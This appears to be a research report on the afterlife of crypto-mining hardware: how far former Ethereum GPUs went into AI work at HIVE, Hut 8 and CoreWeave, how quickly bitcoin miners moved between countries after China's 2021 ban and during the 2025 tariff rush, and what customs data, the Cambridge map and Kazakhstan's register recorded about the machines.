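Some cards needed work before resale. Mining runs a card's memory hot for months, which wears out the soft pads that carry heat away from the memory chips. Replacing them takes about an hour and $25 in materials, according to Tom's Hardware. Its writer serviced a friend's former mining card, an RTX 3080, and lowered the memory temperature in games from 104–106°C to 74–80°C. It then ran as fast as any other RTX 3080 the site had tested. Some cards could not be repaired, and the site had heard of an RTX 3080 on which only 8 of the 10 gigabytes of memory still worked.

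That friend's card is one of the few whose second use is known. Tom's Hardware and other gaming sites assumed that most buyers were gamers. This is plausible because the cards were designed for games and cost less than new ones, but miners with cheap electricity could also have bought them.

### What a sale left on record

The company that runs a large online marketplace normally has the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, a payment record and, if the card was posted, a delivery address. Outsiders see much less. Walton could collect the model, the price and the number sold, but not who bought and sold the cards or whether they had been used for mining.

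The marketplace's own sales records also may not identify the individual card sold. Manufacturers put a serial number on each card, but a buyer and seller can complete a sale without entering it, though it might appear in a photograph or a later warranty claim. Without the number, two successive sales of one RTX 3080 look the same as single sales of two different cards. Even with all of a marketplace's data, a researcher might be unable to reconstruct a card's history.

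Cash sales leave even less of a record. A forum seller who hands over a card in person may keep only a few messages, and no third party has to know about the sale. The first sale of some cards was just as hard to trace. A Shanghai shopkeeper told Cao that, at the peak of the boom, people from mining companies had come in and bought every graphics card in stock with cash.

### Why few mining cards were suited to AI training

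Most mining cards were a poor fit for training large models, because they had too little memory and the rigs connected them too slowly.

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model: two for the parameter, two for the correction calculated at each step, and twelve for a more precise copy and running averages. Training a model with 1.4 billion parameters, small by current standards, therefore takes about 22 gigabytes, not counting the data that passes through it. The standard RTX 3080 has 10 gigabytes and the RTX 3070 has 8. Running the same model takes only about 3 gigabytes, which fits on either card.

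Software can spread training over several cards, but the cards must then exchange data constantly. Cards usually plug into a computer through PCI Express, a standard connection with up to 16 parallel lanes. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, the document it issued to investors in 2025, describes PCI Express as very effective for AI training because of its bandwidth. Mining rigs typically used cheap adapters that gave each card only one lane. One lane was enough for mining, because a card only receives a short description of the next block and occasionally sends back an answer.

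One lane of the widely used third version of PCI Express carries about 1 gigabyte per second. The corrections for a model with 1.4 billion parameters come to 2.8 gigabytes, so a card in such a rig would need nearly three seconds to send them once. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. The dedicated links between H100 accelerators could carry the same data in less than a hundredth of a second. An owner could move the cards into servers with more lanes, but that costs money and doesn't give them more memory.

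These limits matter much less for jobs that fit on one card, so a former mining card could still draw the frames of an animated film or run a small language model. Reliability was still a problem in large installations, because manufacturers had designed the cards for home computers. CoreWeave's founders had to write software to monitor the health of consumer cards that ran around the clock in a warehouse without air conditioning, according to All Global News' *CoreWeave IPO*.

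### What HIVE and Hut 8 did with their cards

HIVE had better hardware for AI than most miners. Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge* reported in September 2022 that its fleet included about 38,000 Nvidia cards from the professional A4000, A5000, A6000 and A40 lines. Together they mined at 2.8 TH/s, or 74 MH/s each. The A40 has 48 gigabytes of memory, nearly five times as much as a standard RTX 3080. HIVE's chief executive, Aydin Kilic, later told BeInCrypto that the company had bought GPUs with features that Ethereum mining didn't require.

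But HIVE was slow to move its cards to AI. Just before the Merge, it was testing other coins to mine and had put only some of its A40s into a cloud computing pilot. In 2023 it ordered new servers from SuperMicro to provide the processors and storage that the cards needed. In July 2023 HIVE still listed 38,000 cards, so it doesn't seem to have sold many. Its trial cloud service was earning a little over $1 million a year, according to Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing*. That is about $27 a year per card across the whole fleet, so most of the cards were probably not doing paid AI work.

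HIVE then began buying accelerators and acquired 96 H100s, according to Pandey (2024), *From Bitcoin Mining to AI*. But the A40s have stayed useful. A HIVE cluster that opened in Paraguay in March 2026 used A40s to train models with 1.4 billion parameters in a two-month project with researchers at Columbia University, according to Miller (2026), *HIVE's Innovation in AI Training Across Borders*. Miller doesn't say where the cards came from. If they are the A40s that HIVE owned in 2022, they went from mining ether to training language models and may have crossed a border.

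There is less evidence of reuse at Hut 8. The 2022 Blockworks article describes 180 Nvidia GPUs that the company installed in a British Columbia data centre that August. They were mining ether and would switch to AI, machine learning or visual effects when customers wanted them. Those 180 cards would be less than 1% of what Hut 8 bought in 2021, even by McDonald's lowest estimate. When Hut 8 later launched a business renting out GPUs for AI, it used 1,000 H100s in a Chicago data centre, according to a company press release. Those were also the only GPUs on its mid-2025 list of computing hardware.

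The two companies therefore did repurpose some of their GPUs for AI, but we can infer little from this about their fleets as a whole. Kiffer and colleagues cite both companies as examples and add that both reported major losses.

### How much of CoreWeave's AI business ran on mining cards?

CoreWeave is the best-known case of a miner that became an AI company. Three commodities traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and mined ether, starting with a single GPU. In 2018 and 2019 it bought cards from distressed miners, expanding its fleet from hundreds of cards to tens of thousands, as chief executive Michael Intrator wrote in a 2021 blog post quoted in NBC New York's *Nvidia turned CoreWeave into a major player in AI* (2025). At its peak the company had 50,000 consumer cards, according to All Global News.

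Accounts differ on why the founders wanted the cards. *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025), a New York Times article, describes the purchases as a bet that AI would eventually need the chips. But Nic Carter, who invested in 2018, recalled in the same article that the company was then pitching a plan to rent GPUs to animators and film-makers. He described the founders' approach as "trading GPUs like commodities", with the aim of finding another use for the cards as soon as mining became unprofitable. The founders may have focused on AI later than their story implies.

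Mining cards seem to have supported CoreWeave's first AI work. In Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*, co-founder Brian Venturo says an acquaintance introduced the founders to the maker of a text adventure game that needed GPUs to run its AI model. CoreWeave also gave computing time to EleutherAI, a group building an open language model, in return for advice on training one. EleutherAI's contacts later founded start-ups, some of which became paying customers. During this period, CoreWeave mined ether whenever its GPUs were otherwise idle. It closed the mining unit in September 2022.

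Mining brought in $9.7 million of CoreWeave's $15.8 million revenue in 2022, or 61%, according to company accounts reported in The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). The rest of the business was still small, at about $6 million. Revenue rose to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024, none of it from mining.

New hardware made that growth possible. A partnership with Nvidia helped CoreWeave obtain scarce GPUs for AI, including H100s, and in 2023 it borrowed $2.3 billion with its chips as collateral. According to Lockwood, it buys complete clusters from manufacturers such as Dell. By March 2025 it had 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres. Even if all 50,000 consumer cards were still running, they would have made up only a fifth of that number and a much smaller share of the computing power. In 2023 the company rented out older, cheaper GPUs alongside its H100s, and these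 may have included some former mining cards, but it is unclear what happened to most of the mining cards.

CoreWeave gained sites, customers and experience of running GPUs in bulk during its mining years. These helped it much more than the cards did when demand for AI took off. CoreWeave also bought most of its used cards three or four years before the Merge, so its history is weak evidence of where miners' cards went in 2022.

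Together, HIVE's 38,000 professional cards, Hut 8's 180 and CoreWeave's 50,000 come to about 88,000, slightly more than 1% of the 7.6 million that dropped out of mining on the first day. This total includes cards that the three companies never used for AI, and it leaves out cards owned by private firms and individuals. Kiffer and colleagues mention owners who rented out their GPUs through decentralised marketplaces, websites that match people who have spare cards with people who need computing power. They don't say how many owners did so, or how many of the rented cards ran AI models.

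## How quickly did mining machines move between countries?

Mining machines can cross an ocean within a week if they are already boxed and sent by air, but getting them running again takes longer. After China banned mining in 2021, bitcoin's network took nearly six months to regain its computing power. Miners had more trouble finding sites with electricity than finding aircraft or ships.

### How fast China's hashrate vanished and came back

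Chinese provinces moved one at a time to shut miners down after the national announcement on 21 May 2021. George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, trace the orders in the four provinces that had about 90% of Chinese bitcoin mining. Inner Mongolia released its measures on 25 May, Xinjiang ordered mines at industrial plants to close on 9 June, Yunnan said on 12 June that it would cut miners' power, and Sichuan told electricity companies to do the same on 18 June. Miners had up to four weeks of general warning but little notice of the shutdown date. Forkast reported that BIT Mining, a listed Chinese company, learned on 19 June that its site in Sichuan would lose power at nine that evening.

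TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* reports that roughly half of bitcoin's computing power disappeared for a time. The low of 57.5 EH/s came on 27 June. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) gives a smaller drop of 38% for June. The difference probably comes from the period measured, since June included weeks when Sichuan was still mining, and chance strongly affects any single day's reading.

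By early September, the hashrate had risen as much as 55% from early July, according to Bloomberg's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021). It was almost back to its old level by 21 December, 177 days after the low.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's figures show where the hashrate went, but they rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. The table's figures for China (40 EH/s) and Kazakhstan (22 EH/s) are each country's share multiplied by the total hashrate.

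| Country | Share, April 2021 | Share, August 2021 | Share, January 2022 | Hashrate, August 2021 | Hashrate, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 0 EH/s | 40 EH/s |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 43 EH/s | 71 EH/s |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 22 EH/s | 25 EH/s |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 14 EH/s | 9 EH/s |

In September 2019 China's share had been 75.5%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

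The August figures almost certainly overstate how much mining had left China. Based on the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's numbers, the whole network grew by 16 EH/s between August and September, from about 121 to 137 EH/s, while China's recorded hashrate rose by 30.5 EH/s. The recorded total for all other countries must therefore have fallen by more than 14 EH/s, even though mining abroad was expanding. This fits the Centre's explanation that many Chinese miners had been connecting through foreign servers and then stopped. Nearly half of China's apparent recovery, at least, was probably hashrate that the Centre's map had placed in other countries in August.

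Mining in China has continued since then. In late 2025 the country had about 14% of a network of more than 1,100 EH/s, according to figures in Bitcoin News. That is about 155 EH/s, slightly more than the whole world had in January 2021. Miners in China must therefore have installed many newer machines despite the ban. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a data centre boom in some energy-rich provinces.

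### What it took to move a machine out of China

BIT Mining made the fastest documented move. On 21 June, two days after it learned of the power cut, the company announced that its first 320 machines had reached Kazakhstan. It expected to have them running by 27 June and to deliver another 2,600 by 1 July. But it had announced in May that it was investing $9.33 million in a Kazakh data centre, so it already had somewhere to send the machines.

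Bit Digital, a New York company with most of its machines in China, took months to move them. *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in 'Great Mining Migration'* (Ostroff and Yu, 2021) reports that it began at the end of 2020 because it expected a crackdown. At the end of April 2021 it still had about 35,000 machines in China. The Block's *BIT Digital is migrating 14,500 bitcoin miners to the US* reports that it sold about 11,000 machines between April and June, some because they would earn too little and some because they were unfit for the long journey. About 9,500 were still in China on 30 June, and the company hoped to have them all in North America by the end of September.

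Packing was slow because shaking can damage the machines. Workers at a warehouse in Shenzhen cleaned, tested and repaired dirty and rusty machines from rural sites before loading them onto planes. Machines entering the United States from China also faced a 25% tariff.

Freight was expensive, but cheap compared with what the machines could earn. *Bitcoin Mining Leaves China* (Duan and Cheng, 2021) reports that one dealer paid 60 to 120 yuan per kilogram for air freight. Even the lower price was about 20 times the average sea rate. At 60 yuan, flying an Antminer S19 abroad cost about 800 yuan, or 4% of its wholesale price of just over 20,000 yuan. Mining one bitcoin cost about $10,000, and its price had averaged more than $30,000 over the previous six months. Machines that arrived early earned even more, because fewer competitors were sharing the same number of new coins.

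In June, a logistics firm in Guangzhou airlifted only about 200 mining machines (3,000 kilograms) to Maryland. An industry source told CoinDesk (2021) that this was "just a small batch" compared with what miners regularly shipped.

Sites were a bigger problem. Bitmain quoted 28 million yuan to build a North American site with room for roughly 3,500 S19s, based on Duan and Cheng's figures. That is about 8,000 yuan per machine, ten times the cost of flying one there. A similar site in China had cost 1 to 3 million yuan. Buyers could wait 14 months for American transformers. One owner brought Chinese equipment to an American factory and found that it didn't match the local voltage. Hosting companies in Russia and Kazakhstan were full. Compute North, an American host, received more requests from Chinese miners than it could accept and was developing five new sites.

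Some owners had barely started moving their machines by autumn. A village in southern China had pooled its money to buy 100,000 machines and run them in Xinjiang. The first 1,000 were due to leave for North America by ship in mid-September, almost four months after the national announcement.

The largest estimate of how many machines left China comes from the Financial Times, as summarised in Mott's *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*. Fourteen of the biggest mining companies reportedly moved more than 2 million machines out of the country in the months after the ban. Another 700,000 sat in storage because they were faulty or not worth the cost of shipping.

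Many of the 2 million machines can't have been mining by the end of the year. BIT Mining's first shipment and Bit Digital's fleet both averaged about 56 or 57 TH/s per machine. At that speed, 2 million machines would produce over 110 EH/s, or three-quarters of all the hashrate recorded outside China in January 2022. That would leave little of it for the miners who were already abroad and the new machines they were buying. Either the estimate is too high or many machines had left China but were not running.

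Russia is the most likely place for idle machines. It received more machines than any other country, according to Notebookcheck's account of the same Financial Times research, yet its recorded hashrate fell by about a third between August and January. BitRiver, a Russian company hosting 200,000 machines from China, told the newspaper that the market had gone from being short of equipment to being short of space.

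Kazakhstan had space at first but not enough electricity. In November 2021 the mining company Xive said it was closing a site in the south because of power shortages (McGregor, 2021, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*). Early the next year, the head of a Kazakh industry association told Forkast that around nine companies had started moving equipment in a single week. BitFuFu, which had shipped 80,000 machines from China to Kazakhstan only the year before, decided to leave for North America.

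### How much of the recovery came from new machines?

The hashrate could have recovered without any machines leaving China if miners elsewhere had bought enough new ones, and many were buying. A North American mining executive told The Information in 2021 that the company would add 100,000 machines in a year, each with a speed of 100 TH/s. Those machines would add 10 EH/s in total, while the recorded hashrate of the whole United States grew by 55 EH/s between January 2021 and January 2022. FXStreet's *Bitcoin hashrate approaches full recovery from China crackdown* (2021) attributed the recovery to both Chinese miners who had set up abroad and expanding North American companies.

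George and colleagues looked for the relocation in trade data by comparing mining equipment with similar electronics, such as scanners and keyboards, before and after the ban. China's exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose by 30% relative to the other products, mostly because of sales to the United States. In a similar comparison, American imports of mining machines rose by 58%, with increases from both China and other countries.

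The increase in American imports peaked several months after the ban. An earlier peak would be more likely if Chinese miners had simply been getting rid of idle machines, and George and colleagues conclude that the main cause was growing demand from American miners. But slow packing and full hosting sites could also have delayed used machines, and the product codes don't separate used machines from new ones.

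The increase in trade was also small. George and colleagues estimate that the ban added $39.1 million a month to American imports of mining equipment from China. At $12,000 each, the price Ostroff and Yu give for a new machine, this would pay for about 3,300 machines a month. The growth in American hashrate between June 2021 and January 2022 would have required about 67,000 S19s a month, roughly 20 times as many. Used machines cost less, and some importers may have declared low values, but the gap is large. Much of the American growth therefore probably came from machines that miners had ordered before the ban or that were made outside China.

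### Seven days in April 2025

The 2025 rush to beat US tariffs is a better test of transport speed alone, because the buyers had a deadline and their machines were new. On 2 April the United States announced a 10% duty on imports starting 5 April, and higher rates starting 9 April for many countries, including 36% for Thailand, 32% for Indonesia and 24% for Malaysia. Bitmain had production lines in all three countries.

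Sealion Cargo, a Canadian freight company, helped charter five aircraft and organised dozens of trucks and barges to get $330 million worth of equipment out of the three countries, according to *US tariffs sparked rush to get bitcoin mining gear out of Asia* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Top models cost $4,000 to $5,000 each at the time (McGrath, 2025, *Bitcoin miners in U.S. fear wipeout*). If the cargo consisted entirely of these models, it contained 66,000 to 82,500 machines.

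Other companies moved smaller numbers:

- Compass Mining rushed 3,000 machines over the Canadian border.
- World Air Logistics filled three chartered planes near Bangkok after 57 truck trips. Two left on 7 April and the third on 8 April.
- AsicXchange, a hardware trader in Montreal, flew in $6 million worth of machines on about 60 pallets. It paid $800,000 for shipping, more than three times the usual amount, and lost $100,000 on the deal, as Khalili, in *Charter Planes and Bidding Wars*, recounts.
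- EES Freight Services arranged a barge from the Indonesian island of Batam to Singapore at one day's notice. A plane it had chartered to fly machines out of Batam was delayed because the airport had no forklifts.

Luxor, an American mining services company, had less success. On 3 April it had under 48 hours to ship about 5,600 machines from Thailand before the tariffs began, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tariffs disrupt bitcoin mining supply chain rooted in Asia* (2025). Two weeks later it had brought in about 3,000, some of which belonged to partners.

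Luxor also tried to charter a plane for a client's $12 million order from Malaysia and Thailand. It had a bid of $1.76 million ready at midnight on 3 April, but by morning the price was $3.5 million, and Luxor gave up. Beating the 9 April deadline would have reduced the duty by 14 percentage points on Malaysian machines and 26 on Thai ones, saving $1.7 million to $3.1 million on the whole order. At the new price, the charter would have cost more than it saved unless the plane landed before 5 April. The order arrived in batches in April and May.

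Trucks queued outside factories, many of which were closed for Eid. At Bangkok's main airport, so many pallets had piled up that importers struggled to get their cargo through the scanners and onto planes they had already paid for. Then, on 9 April, the United States suspended the higher tariff rates for 90 days.

When new US tariffs took effect in August, importers had almost no need to rush because they had had months to bring machines in gradually. By then, duties of 21.6% on machines from South-East Asia and 57.6% on those from China were pushing shipments towards Canada and other markets, according to Luxor, cited in *Trump's latest tariff overhaul squeezes US bitcoin miners* (The Block, 2025).

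The shortest time in which legal owners are known to have moved tens of thousands of machines between continents is about a week. Those machines were already boxed and ready for collection. Buyers whose orders weren't finished could only wait or pay the tariff, and owners of used machines would first have had to unplug, clean and pack them.

### When American customs held machines back

Delays at American ports began as early as September 2024, according to a logistics director at Compass Mining quoted by The Standard. By November, customs had held some shipments for nearly two months at ports including San Francisco and Detroit. No BS Bitcoin's *Bitmain Antminer Units Halted at U.S. Customs for Months* reports that, according to seven American miners, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment, had asked for the holds. The holds applied to Bitmain's latest models,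 and sources said its rivals' machines were not targeted.

Taras Kulyk of the broker Synteq Digital told Reuters that as many as 10,000 machines were stuck at the peak. That was small compared with the April airlift, but it mattered to the companies affected. One operation in Oklahoma was waiting for 2,000 machines. Bit Digital considered itself lucky because its 700 arrived only a couple of weeks late. Customs also charged importers a fee for inspection and storage, which could exceed half a million dollars.

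The authorities did not publicly explain the holds. Kulyk and Luxor's Ethan Vera both said officials had raised concerns about radio emissions from the machines, which the two men considered groundless. Another possible reason is that some machines contained chips from Sophgo, a Chinese AI chip company affiliated with Bitmain. In January 2025 the United States blacklisted Sophgo, which had allegedly acted as a middleman between the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions. The holds began before the blacklisting, so the blacklisting can't have prompted them, but officials may already have been suspicious of Sophgo.

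American officials also investigated whether someone could control Bitmain's machines remotely and use them to damage the power grid. The investigation continued into at least early 2025, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

In early 2025 customs began releasing the machines. Kulyk said thousands had been released, while Vera said most of the held shipments were still at customs. The holds therefore lasted weeks for some owners and months for others, but they affected only certain brands at certain ports, and other routes stayed open. One site owner told The Standard that customs inspected almost all mining machines arriving by air and asked for certificates showing where they came from.

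### Bitmain as its own exporter

Machines can also cross a border without being sold. After the 2022 crash, Bitmain had a large stock of unsold S19s but kept making newer models, because it could have lost its place at TSMC if it had cut production. Between July 2023 and March 2024, it imported more than 50 EH/s of S19 XP machines into the United States, according to customs records in TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain’s US Bitcoin Mining Footprint Under Scrutiny*. At the model's rated speed of about 140 TH/s, that is roughly 360,000 machines, or 40,000 a month. Together they had a higher hashrate than all the machines in the United States in August 2021.

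Bitmain placed some of its own machines with American hosting companies and mined with them. Lawsuits in Texas, Tennessee and Mississippi revealed at least 16,000 of these machines, including some newer S21s. Bitmain also sold 5,000 refurbished machines to a company in Iowa for $4.935 million. The buyer sued, alleging that Bitmain hadn't cleaned or tested them as promised.

In June 2025 Bitmain's Chinese subsidiary began sending electronic parts to an affiliate in Delaware, and it had shipped about 187,000 kilograms by late July, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Funnels 187 Tons of Antminer Parts to Skirt US Tariffs* (2025). Bitmain had announced an American facility the previous December, so it probably meant to assemble machines there. The parts weigh about as much as 12,000 complete S19s, but the weight alone doesn't show how many machines they would make.

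### Where the old machines went

Old machines tend to go where electricity is cheap. After China's ban on mining, more expensive models went to richer countries, according to Notebookcheck, while older models that used a lot of power could still be profitable in Venezuela. Paraguay also received machines from China and has since attracted other mining companies.

Freight costs limit this trade. The firm that flew machines from Guangzhou to Maryland advertised prices from $9.37 per kilogram, or about $140 for a 15-kilogram machine. That is around 3% of the price of a top model in 2025, but 14% of the $987 that Bitmain charged for each refurbished machine in Iowa. The cheapest machines are therefore likely to travel by sea or stay where they are, like the 700,000 that Chinese companies left in storage.

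Many used machines could move between countries. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed mining firms and projected that miners across the bitcoin network would retire 61.8 EH/s of machines by the end of 2024, equal to about 650,000 S19s. It expected 86.9% of this hardware to be repurposed or recycled. The Centre also found new mining activity in South America and the Middle East, but it didn't track whether retired machines went there. Cango bought 50 EH/s of installed machines from Bitmain in a deal announced in November 2024. More recently, it has been moving capacity to cheaper regions and shutting down its least efficient machines.

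### Days, weeks and months

The cases differ mainly in whether the machines were packed and whether a powered site was waiting for them.

| Case | Time taken | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff rush, April 2025 | Up to 7 days for most of the urgent cargo | Aircraft and space at airports |
| BIT Mining's first shipment to Kazakhstan, 2021 | 8 days from power cut to planned restart | A site arranged in advance |
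| American customs holds, 2024–25 | 2 weeks to 2 months or more | Inspections and paperwork |
| Bit Digital's departure from China, 2021 | About 4 months from the national announcement, as planned | Packing, freight and hosting space |
| Recovery of bitcoin's hashrate, 2021 | Nearly 6 months from the low | Electricity and deliveries of new machines |
| Bitmain's S19 XP shipments, 2023–24 | 9 months for more than 50 EH/s | Probably demand and hosting space |

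Hashrate is a poor measure of travel time because machines add nothing to it while they are at sea or while they sit without power after arriving. Some of the machines that left China in 2021 may have spent a week in transit and the rest of the year in a warehouse.

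## Did anyone keep a record of who owned the machines and where they were?

Nobody kept a complete record of who owned mining machines and where they were, and the partial records usually stopped covering a machine once its first owner sold it. Customs offices recorded where new machines went, mining pools could see roughly where machines connected to the internet, and a few governments made miners register. Lenders kept the best records of ownership because they needed to know what they could seize if a miner stopped paying.

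### Customs records

In an International Monetary Fund study published in July 2026, Komaromi and colleagues used China's monthly export figures from January 2018 to August 2023 to estimate how much bitcoin mining hardware each country imported. They used Chinese data because, according to their study, all the major makers of bitcoin machines are in mainland China.

Customs offices sort goods by numerical codes, and no code is reserved for mining machines. Bitmain's website and other public information suggested three possible codes. The study uses two, 8471.41.90 and 8471.50.40, and leaves the third out of its main estimates because the goods under it were so cheap that they were probably parts. The two codes cover computers and processing units, so they also include some equipment unrelated to mining. To limit this problem, the study looks for surges, when a country's imports rose well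 above their earlier trend. Argentina had one of the largest, with imports in 2021–22 about 700% above the 2018–20 average.

About 32% of the mainland's recorded exports of bitcoin machines went to Hong Kong, but most of these machines only passed through, and there is no evidence of much mining in the city. Komaromi and colleagues therefore removed these shipments and added Hong Kong's own re-exports to other countries. Hong Kong's codes are broader than the mainland's, so the re-export data probably includes more ordinary computers.

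The results agree well with the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's map of bitcoin mining. Between 2019 and 2022, countries that imported a lot of hardware for the size of their economy also tended to have a large share of the hashrate on the map. The agreement is useful because the two methods have different weaknesses. A miner can disguise an internet address in minutes, which can mislead the map but doesn't change customs records. The two sources rank countries similarly, but this doesn't show that either has the right number of machines.

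Export data can't show who owns a machine. Komaromi and colleagues point out that a mine in one country may belong to residents of another, and customs offices record only the physical shipment. The data also can't show how much mining happens in China, which still had 21% of recorded hashrate in January 2022. Machines made outside China are missing too, so anyone repeating the study today would also need export data from the South-East Asian countries where Bitmain has production lines.

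Komaromi and colleagues argue that omitting second-hand trade would affect their conclusions only if used machines went to noticeably different countries from new ones. There is some evidence that they did, because expensive and older models went to different places after China's ban. Chinese customs may have counted used machines when they left China, but not when they left their first destination. If BitFuFu sent its 80,000 machines from Kazakhstan to North America, the Chinese figures would still show them in Kazakhstan.

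Graphics cards are harder to follow this way than bitcoin machines. Cool weather makes mining cheaper, so it should attract mining hardware, but gamers and designers buy graphics cards in any climate. When Komaromi and colleagues added codes that include graphics cards, the estimated effect of a country's temperature on imports fell by more than half.

### What mining pools could see

The Cambridge map relied on internet addresses. A mining machine has to contact its pool, and the pool's server then receives an address that usually indicates a country. CCAF's *Methodology*, the Cambridge centre's account of the map, explains that each participating pool added up its hashrate by country and sent the centre only the totals. The centre combined these and assumed that the rest of the network had the same distribution. Three or four pools took part at any one time, with between 32% and 38% of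 bitcoin's hashrate.

Miners can defeat this method with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server somewhere else. One pool's data showed so much mining in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance redistributed the hashrate among other provinces. The map also showed 3.06% of the world's hashrate in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either country. Their combined share was larger than Russia's recorded share in January 2022.

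Miners normally have a reason to avoid distant servers, because the extra delay can cost them a reward if another miner's block reaches the network first. The centre therefore expected VPNs to cause only moderate errors, except after a sudden shock such as China's ban, when hiding became worth more than the lost income. So the map was least reliable in the months when the most machines were moving.

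Even if the addresses had all been accurate, the map could not have been used to track individual machines or their owners, because the centre never saw the addresses. It had chosen this approach partly to protect miners' privacy. It had also considered listing individual mines, but decided that a list would take too much work to maintain, would be likely to miss some mines and would be hard to verify. A government compiling a register would face the same problems, although it could order miners to answer.

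The map's last figures are for January 2022, and Komaromi and colleagues describe the project as discontinued. It is unclear why it ended. The method depended on pools that could stop sharing data, and one of them, ViaBTC, supplied none after November 2021. By the second half of 2024, two of the three remaining pools, BTC.com and Poolin, each had about 1% of bitcoin's hashrate or less. A new map using the same three pools would rely almost entirely on the third, the American pool Foundry.

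### What miners said about their old machines

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed mining companies for its 2025 report. Of the 97 that registered, 49 completed the survey, and they had 48% of bitcoin's hashrate. American companies were much more willing to take part than others. The United States had 75.4% of the hashrate in the survey, compared with 36% in another estimate that the centre cites, and the survey had no data from China.

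The survey is one of the few sources on what happens to retired bitcoin machines. Firms could choose more than one answer, and three-quarters said they sell, donate or repurpose the machines, while 24% had a recycling programme, 26% were still working out a plan and 3% had no plan. They expected 13.1% of the machines they were retiring to become waste. The centre estimated total waste for 2024 at 2.3 kilotonnes, the weight of about 160,000 Antminer S19s. That is well below estimates in peer-reviewed studies, mainly because the centre assumed that miners sell or recycle most of their old hardware.

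The rest of the machines due to retire in the second half of 2024 were equal to about 565,000 S19s. The centre did not separate the machines miners would sell from those they would reuse or recycle, so the number sold could be anywhere from a small part of this total to nearly all of it. The total is also a forecast by the sellers, which nobody checked with the buyers.

### Kazakhstan's register of machines

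Kazakhstan has come closest to a working register of mining hardware, though it began by registering companies. In October 2020, the Ministry of Digital Development's *On approval of the Rules for informing about digital mining activities* (2020) introduced a system for miners to notify the government. The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners* (2022) reports that the ministry had registered 146 firms by the start of 2022.

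Many miners had not registered. In March 2022 Kazakhstan's Financial Monitoring Agency announced that it had forced 51 companies to stop mining, registered 25 businesses that had been operating illegally, and confiscated equipment worth about $194 million (The Block, *Kazakhstan has confiscated nearly $200 million in mining equipment from unregistered miners*). At $3,000 to $12,000 each, roughly the price range of good machines in 2021, that would be between 16,000 and 65,000 machines.

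Another 55 companies closed voluntarily. According to ForkLog's *Over 100 Bitcoin-mining firms shut down in Kazakhstan*, they dismantled and removed their machines, and the agency linked some of the firms to prominent business people and a former head of the national gas company. It is unclear where the machines went.

In May 2022 Kazakhstan's government began requiring much more information from miners. According to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Orders Crypto Miners to Register With Authorities* (2022), they had to report details including the mine's location, power consumption and internet addresses. They also had to submit a customs declaration or another document showing that they had obtained their equipment legally. This connected the register to an earlier record of the same hardware, which is the first step towards a chain of custody.

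A law that took effect on 1 April 2023 made mining a licensed activity in Kazakhstan, according to the National Bank of Kazakhstan's *Regulation of the digital assets market*. *Article 9. Licensing of digital mining activities*, published on zakonpravo.kz, sets out the law's two kinds of three-year licence, one for miners with their own data centre and one for those who rent space. The authorities can suspend a licence for one to six months if the miner fails to report a change in its information.

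The same law requires the government to keep a register of mining hardware. eGov.kz's *Inclusion (exclusion) of a hardware and software package for digital mining* describes the state website that miners use to add machines to the register or remove them. A sale between two licensed miners would presumably lead to one removal and one new entry. If the buyer were abroad or had no licence, there would be only a removal, and the register would depend on the seller to report it.

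Kazakhstan has registered 415,000 machines since 2023, according to the crypto data site CryptoRank. *Kazakhstan Crypto Market Hits $1.4B, Eyes Top Spot*, a Catenaa article about an op-ed by the vice minister of digital development, gives the same number. The vice minister may be the source of both figures. The government had issued 84 licences, of which 64 were active, 13 suspended and 7 revoked.

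Official production figures suggest that far fewer than the 415,000 registered machines were running. Valiyeva reports in *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners* that licensed miners produced about 2,300 bitcoin in 2025. The network issued about 164,000 new coins that year, so Kazakhstan's licensed miners had roughly 1.4% of the hashrate. The network grew from about 800 to 1,100 EH/s during the year, which puts their share at 11 to 15 EH/s, equal to 120,000 to 160,000 S19s. If all the registered machines had been mining bitcoin, each would have averaged only 27 to 37 TH/s, about a third of an S19's speed.

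Several things could explain this. The 415,000 may be a running total that includes machines whose owners have since removed them from the register. Some machines may have been idle or very old, or owners may have sold them abroad without reporting it. Miners may also have declared fewer coins than they produced. The government has accredited five mining pools, three of which were still operating. If the pools share their data, officials could test some of these explanations by comparing the pools' hashrate with the number of machines on the register.

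By August 2026 there were 78 registered mining companies, the most since late 2023, according to Valiyeva. Forty-three of them kept their machines in other companies' data centres. Production was still falling, to about 520 bitcoin in the first five months of the year. That month the government gave miners a new reason to cooperate by letting those who join its "strategic" mining scheme buy electricity directly from producers at regulated maximum prices, in return for 10% of their coins after electricity costs.

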